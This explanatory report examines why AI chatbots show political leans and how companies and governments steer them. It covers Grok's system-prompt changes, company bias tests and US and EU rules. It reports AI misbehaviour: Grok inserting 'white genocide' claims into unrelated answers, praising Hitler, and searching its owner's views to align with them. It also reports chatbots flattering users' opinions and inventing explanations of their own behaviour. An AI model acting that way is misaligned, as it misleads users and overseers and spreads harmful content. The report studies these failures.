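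The study's supplementary tests weaken this explanation. In March, Miyazaki and Hall repeated the experiment with search turned off. The effect of a left-wing opinion became much smaller for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not for GPT-4o Mini or Grok. Among newer models, a left-wing opinion raised GPT-5.4's recommendations for the Communists by 56 points with search and 60 without it, and Claude Opus 4.6's by 43 and 42 points. Newspapers were the main source in 48 per cent of Grok's answers when it searched only the web, yet it recommended the Communists to opponents of constitutional change almost every time.

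So the models must already associate left-wing opinions with the Communist Party. The free newspaper could have contributed to this if it was in their training text. The party's name may matter too. GPT-5 Mini was 60 points more likely to recommend the Communists to voters who wanted closer relations with China, although the party had answered "neither" when a newspaper asked whether it supported that. The prompt also allowed only one choice, so when three parties fit a voter equally well, a slight association with one of them can decide nearly every answer.

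For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) recorded what five models searched for and cited when asked a simple question about each of the 35 US Senate races. They repeated the questions every day for 18 days before the midterm elections and collected more than 15,750 answers. Most pairs of models shared less than a tenth of their sources, even for the same question on the same day. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites and almost a fifth to candidates' sites, while more than half of Claude's went to news. Claude searched for polls in 30 per cent of its answers but for the candidates' positions in only 6 per cent.

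The news outlet used most often was also different for each model, with GPT using the Associated Press, Claude using Yahoo, Gemini using PBS and Grok using the New York Times. This suggests that search results may not be the main source of political lean, since one might otherwise expect the models to lean in different directions, and Grok's answers to resemble the New York Times more than they do. The evidence is limited, because Miyazaki and Thompson counted sources but didn't score the answers for slant, and most tests that place Grok to the right of ChatGPT didn't use search. Relying on a candidate's own website is a more obvious risk than favouring one news outlet, especially in a race that few journalists cover.

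### Whether accuracy pays

The philosopher Dan Williams offers an economic reason for chatbots' positions in an essay of 3 March 2026, which Language Log identifies as the source of the word "technocratising" in the debate over Burn-Murdoch's article. He argues that social media gave the public's beliefs and ways of talking more influence at the expense of experts, while language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*).

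Hvylya reports Williams's argument that AI companies compete on accuracy. A company that sells answers to law firms and hospitals loses customers when the answers are wrong, whereas a social network can make money from a false post if people keep scrolling. On this view, training a model to be reliable for these customers will also tend to make it repeat what experts say about vaccines or tariffs, even if the company has no political aim.

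The obvious objection is that companies also profit from agreeable answers. People like to hear that they are right, and if they rate such replies higher, training will produce more of them. AI Productivity's *LLMs May Push Public Opinion Back Toward Expert Consensus* notes that Williams acknowledges the problem of sycophancy. The incentives for accuracy and agreement may apply to different questions. In Timoneda's conversations, most models gave climate sceptics nearly the same answers as everyone else, but all of them followed the user's opinion on pineapple pizza. An error about the climate can embarrass a company, but nobody can prove it wrong about pizza. Most policy questions fall between the two, and there is no expert answer to their moral side.

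Companies also want to avoid controversy, which doesn't always lead chatbots to favour experts. When Hall asked GPT-5.4 about a congressional primary in Florida, it compared what the candidates said about themselves without checking their voting records or what economists think of their plans. An answer like this avoids offending anyone, but it repeats campaign material instead of giving expert opinion.

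### Telling the causes apart

If rival companies' chatbots lean the same way, the cause is probably something they share, such as web text or standard training methods. If two versions of a chatbot share a base model but lean differently, the difference must come from post-training or something added later, such as the system prompt. If a lean disappears when search is turned off, it came from the search results.

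The direction of the lean seems to have a shared cause. GPT, Claude and DeepSeek lean left in most tests, and even xAI's models fell on the Democratic side of the CES scale. DeepSeek is a Chinese company with little reason to please American liberals. The training collections that Ceron and colleagues studied don't overlap, yet their positions across the eight policy areas had an average correlation of 0.96, so companies that gather their text separately could easily end up with similar politics. But rivals would also resemble each other under Williams's theory, or if they copied each other's methods, so we can't tell these explanations apart from the companies' agreement alone.

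Differences in the size of the lean are more likely to come from post-training than from the training text. OpenAI's models looked far more one-sided than Google's, both to American raters and in the Washington Post's test. If the companies' training text is as similar as the open collections are, it can hardly explain a gap that large.

Outsiders usually can't tell why a chatbot's political lean changes between versions. Grok moved to the right on many questions in July 2025, and between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 it stopped following liberal users' views on abortion. A change within one company's product suggests post-training or a new system prompt, but a new version can also have a new base model. Even among the three open models that Ceron and colleagues chose, only OLMo 3 came with the data and intermediate versions needed to trace a lean from one stage of training to the next. OpenAI, Google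 and xAI have the intermediate versions of their own models and could run the same comparison.

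## When companies and governments set the direction

Good evidence that someone chose a chatbot's political direction includes an instruction, an admission, and a change in the chatbot's answers that follows a dated change in its instructions and goes the same way. An instruction alone shows only that someone tried, because the chatbot may not follow it.

### Grok and its instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The term refers to the false claim that white people there are the victims of an extermination campaign. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked Grok about a player's statistics. Grok gave them, then added a monologue on attacks against white farmers. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt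 on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said the change had bypassed its code review and the company had reversed it.

xAI has admitted that somebody chose the direction, but it didn't name the person, and it is much less clear whether the company itself made the choice. SpaceDaily reports that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had earlier accused South Africa's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". That makes people suspicious, but it doesn't show that he ordered the change. Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the topic, but chatbots often make up explanations for their own behaviour.

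After this episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to IT-Online. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* notes that Anthropic was the only other major company found to publish its own. Some of the evidence against xAI therefore exists only because it is more open than most of its rivals.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how New York Times reporters compared Grok's answers under the published system prompts from different dates. Through Grok's programming interface, they asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" for answering that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier,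 which several studies support, and promised a fix. By 6 July the prompt told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, and Grok associated the left with more violent incidents.

Fortune (2025) reports that the July instructions also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The Times, as quoted by FlowingData (2025), found that by 11 July Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The instructions pushed Grok to the right overall without giving xAI much control over individual topics.

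Brookings thinks that fine-tuning, a form of post-training, is the most likely cause of Grok's shift. The Times test suggests that xAI's prompts are a more likely cause, because a version of Grok sold to businesses without them gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The prompts may also help explain why tests of Grok have had different results. The Washington Post used its own system prompt, so its test would have missed any slant that came from the instructions xAI gives Grok on X.

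Musk himself has also come close to admitting deliberate steering. In July 2025 an X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". As Brookings recounts, Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and wrote that he would fix it in the morning. The next day a new version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". It is hard to find a clearer case of an owner deliberately steering a chatbot, at least in what it says.

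In the same month, when people asked Grok 4 about US immigration policy, its reasoning showed it searching for Musk's views. xAI's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, then looked for what xAI or Musk might have said so that it could align itself with the company. The Decoder found nothing in Grok 4's official prompt that told it to consult Musk. xAI later added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. If xAI's account is right, nobody told Grok to follow its owner's politics, so this report classifies the episode as incidental, even though it looks like deliberate steering.

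xAI probably did not want Grok to praise Hitler either, as the chatbot did while it was calling itself "MechaHitler". According to The Decoder, the company blamed both an outdated instruction that made Grok mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones, and instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect statements. xAI had chosen to make Grok more provocative, but it apologised for how far Grok went.

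That apology also quoted an instruction telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, but Willison points out that this text doesn't appear in the history of prompts that xAI had published. A published instruction can therefore prove that someone tried to steer a chatbot, but not finding one doesn't prove that nobody did.

The evidence of intent is weaker for Grok's behaviour since then. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study in which six models carried out 77 writing tasks on 107 Swedish political issues, producing about 148,000 texts. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal and compared the results with the parties' positions in the 2026 election. Five models usually came out near the middle of Swedish politics, while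 Grok deviated clearly on migration, crime and gender. In the Washington Post's test, Grok gave a purely right-leaning answer on trans rights, which The Decoder takes as a sign of intervention because it matches Musk's public position. The Decoder may well be right, but nobody has matched these answers to an instruction with a known date, and a model can pick up its owner's views by itself, as Grok 4 already has.

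### Conservative chatbots that give left-leaning answers

Gab advertises its chatbot, Arya, as conservative, and Arya leaned that way in tests by Brookings. When asked to rate both parties from 0 to 100, nearly all the chatbots refused or gave each party 50, but Arya gave the Democrats 20 and the Republicans 70. It was also the most conservative of the seven chatbots on the Political Compass. However, it changed its answer on 42.5 per cent of the questions when Brookings repeated them, and it sometimes garbled the wording of the option it had chosen.

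In the Washington Post's free-text test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder. Gab seems to have taught the model to pick conservative options from a list without changing much of what it writes when explaining a policy. Those explanations may still come mostly from the underlying model's training text. The Decoder suggests something similar for Grok, which may have been trained on the same data as other chatbots or on their answers.

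Another method, changing the sources a chatbot cites, doesn't necessarily change its answers. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, runs on the AI search engine Perplexity and cites only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative. Its answers still placed it on the left in both quizzes. Many of the articles it cited had little to do with the question. When Brookings asked about public funding for broadcasters, for example, it cited one article on broadcasting alongside others on education, Trump at the United Nations and the Chinese Communist Party.

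### Balance by design

Google's Gemini presented both sides in nearly all its answers to the Washington Post, and in the Brookings test it refused every quiz question on the grounds that an AI has no political beliefs. Web text alone is unlikely to produce such consistency, since base models readily take sides. Google almost certainly trained or instructed Gemini to behave this way, though this is an inference from its behaviour, without an instruction or a dated change to support it. Gemini's behaviour does show that a company can change how a chatbot presents politics far more thoroughly than Gab managed to change Arya's opinions.

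Anthropic publishes its instructions for how Claude should discuss politics. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that the company has rewarded in training since early 2024. One is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal, and another is to acknowledge "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". The consumer app's system prompt also calls for even-handedness. So Anthropic deliberately shapes how Claude talks about politics, although its stated aim is to avoid moving users in either direction.

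These standards don't apply to everyone who uses the model. Businesses that use Claude through its programming interface may configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. A user of such a service could therefore encounter a slant that comes from the business's configuration rather than from Anthropic or the training data.

### Chinese models

Chinese law openly sets a political direction for chatbots. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that undermines state power or national unity. DeepSeek's own app is well known for declining to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, which matches the published rules.

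On American policy, though, DeepSeek's lean looks like that of its American rivals and probably has the same unintended origins in training text and ratings. No known rule requires a Chinese company to favour higher taxes or gun control in the United States. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek argued against the death penalty in the Washington Post's test, although human rights groups believe that China executes more people than any other country. A model that repeated its government's positions would be unlikely to give that answer. DeepSeek was also among the models near the middle in the Swedish study that Chalmers University of Technology describes.

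Users can fairly easily notice a refusal to discuss Tiananmen and look elsewhere. It would be harder for them to spot that a DeepSeek answer about Taiwan leaves out one side's case, and tests built from American policy questions would not detect the omission.

### How OpenAI tests for bias

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish tests on which their models do well, while outside tests show a clear left lean. The companies' tests measure different things.

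OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative wording. For example, the neutral question about the border covers its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the strongly conservative version describes an invasion and asks why the military isn't being used.

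A grading model, GPT-5 thinking, then checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. It scores the answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity also scored above zero.

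These scores don't show which way a model leans, so a model with a slight left slant in every answer could get the same average as one that slants left half the time and right the other half. The only result comparing the two sides is that strongly worded liberal questions pulled the models away from objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did. Benj Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, also objects that OpenAI never defines bias and instead lists behaviours it wants to discourage.

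OpenAI reports that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses in real use show any sign of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, however. If 5.75 per cent were political, the share Anthropic found for Claude, at most about one political response in 570 would show bias. If only 1 per cent were political, at most one in 100 would. Even that is far below the third of GPT-5.5's answers that gave only left-leaning arguments in the LessWrong test without a system prompt.

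The large number of non-political chats can't explain the gap by itself. Many of the political ones are probably requests for drafts or plain facts, which leave little room for bias, whereas the Post's questions were all contentious. OpenAI's neutral border question is also easy to answer in a balanced way, because it is close to a request for several perspectives. And the company hasn't explained how high a response must score to count as showing signs of bias, so outsiders can't compare its figure with anyone else's.

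OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, repeats the company's commitment to political neutrality and rules out designing ChatGPT to hide relevant facts or viewpoints in order to nudge users. It does not report a new bias score.

### How Anthropic tests for bias

Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests, such as one for a persuasive essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and one for the same kind of essay in favour of the Republicans'. A grading model checks whether the two replies are equally helpful and detailed. If one request gets three full paragraphs and the other a few bullet points, the pair counts against the model being tested. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, including requests for stories, jokes, analysis and opinions.

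| Model (November 2025) | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its own |

Anthropic treats the differences between the top four as too small to matter. Claude's system prompt told it to be even-handed, whereas GPT-5 had no system prompt, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to OpenAI. Newer Claude models don't seem to depend much on the prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports 98.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9 per cent for the previous Mythos. The gain came from requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of something. The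 model refused 2.1 per cent of political requests, down from 5.1 per cent.

A chatbot could do well on this test and still lean left. Suppose it writes equally good essays for and against single-payer health care on request, but supports single-payer whenever a user simply asks whether it is a good idea. The Post's questions would reveal this lean, but most of Anthropic's pairs would not, because in them the user has already picked the side. This difference is probably why Grok scored 96 per cent for even-handedness only months after xAI had pushed its answers to the right, and why Claude could score about 95 per cent even though the Post found many one-sided answers.

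The results partly agree. The Post's and Anthropic's tests put the four companies they both covered in the same order, from most to least balanced: Google, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI. This isn't strong evidence, because the orders would match by chance about once in 24 times and the tests used different versions of the models. But placing Gemini first and GPT last also fits Americans' ratings in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall.

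The choice of grader is a fairly small problem. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdicts on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 per cent. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 and Claude differed most on Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful but avoided the request. Agreement shows that the graders apply the same rule, but that rule may be the wrong one for detecting a political lean.

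Anthropic has published its questions and grading instructions, so others can repeat the test. Brookings criticises both companies' evaluations for a lack of transparency and calls for a shared industry standard with outside testers. The criticism applies more to OpenAI, which gives no way to reproduce its results. In April, Anthropic was still working with three outside organisations on a review of political conversations and free expression, according to its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

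### Government rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", but does not restrict what companies may offer the public. According to Fortune (2025), the order bans systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as the example of such an agenda.

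The order prohibits developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements in a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. This rule is much narrower than the order's title suggests. A left lean that came from web text by accident would not obviously break it, and a company that published a slanted system prompt could argue that it had disclosed the slant.

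Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that it was still unclear in October 2025 how companies could comply with the order. That December, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to ask suppliers for documents such as usage policies and model descriptions. The order rests on presidential authority alone, so a later president could withdraw it.

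Trump's order has had little visible effect on the chatbots. Among mainstream chatbots, Brookings found a shift to the right only in Grok, whose prompts were already changing before Trump signed the order. The Post still found a left lean in most models almost a year later. Companies may have responded in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their bias tests within four months of the order, though Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024.

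The European Union's AI Act deals with manipulation instead of political balance. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if a system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that openly gives mostly left-leaning arguments almost certainly doesn't meet these conditions.

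A secret instruction like the one Velez and colleagues tested comes closer, because it hides the attempt to persuade. But eight weeks of exposure barely moved opinion, so a regulator would struggle to show significant harm. The act also places extra duties on makers of AI systems intended to influence an election or how people vote, which it lists as high-risk. Because that category depends on a system's intended use, a general chatbot with an accidental political lean would probably fall outside it.

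### Whether a demand for neutrality sets a direction

If most chatbots lean left, an effective order to be neutral will move their answers to the right. The government and the companies know this in advance, so it seems naive to treat the shift as an accident. The US order also singles out particular ideas. According to Brookings, its examples of ideological bias include "transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", all of which American conservatives associate with the left. A company that wanted government contracts would have reason to check its answers on systemic racism more carefully than its answers on, for example, gun rights. Schaul reports that Democrats worry the order will tilt AI to the right.

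However, correcting a lean can help one side without creating a new lean, just as a referee who has favoured the home team helps the visitors by becoming fair. Users also seem to want this correction, since they trusted neutral answers more in the study that Harrison describes. A rule requiring a chatbot to explain both sides leaves users free to choose, whereas Musk's correction replaced one answer with another.

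A fair way to tell the two apart is to swap the parties and see whether the rule stays the same. Anthropic's paired requests pass, because the test would penalise a chatbot equally for writing worse essays for Democrats or for Republicans. The order's demand for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" also passes, but its list of examples fails. An instruction to distrust the mainstream media fails too, at least in the United States, where Republicans already distrust it far more than Democrats do.

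The US order requires both truthfulness and neutrality, but even a rule that treats the parties alike can conflict with accuracy. After Grok's owner complained of bias, its answers moved away from a claim about political violence that several studies support. An agency that tested its chatbots only for balance would have had no reason to object to that change.
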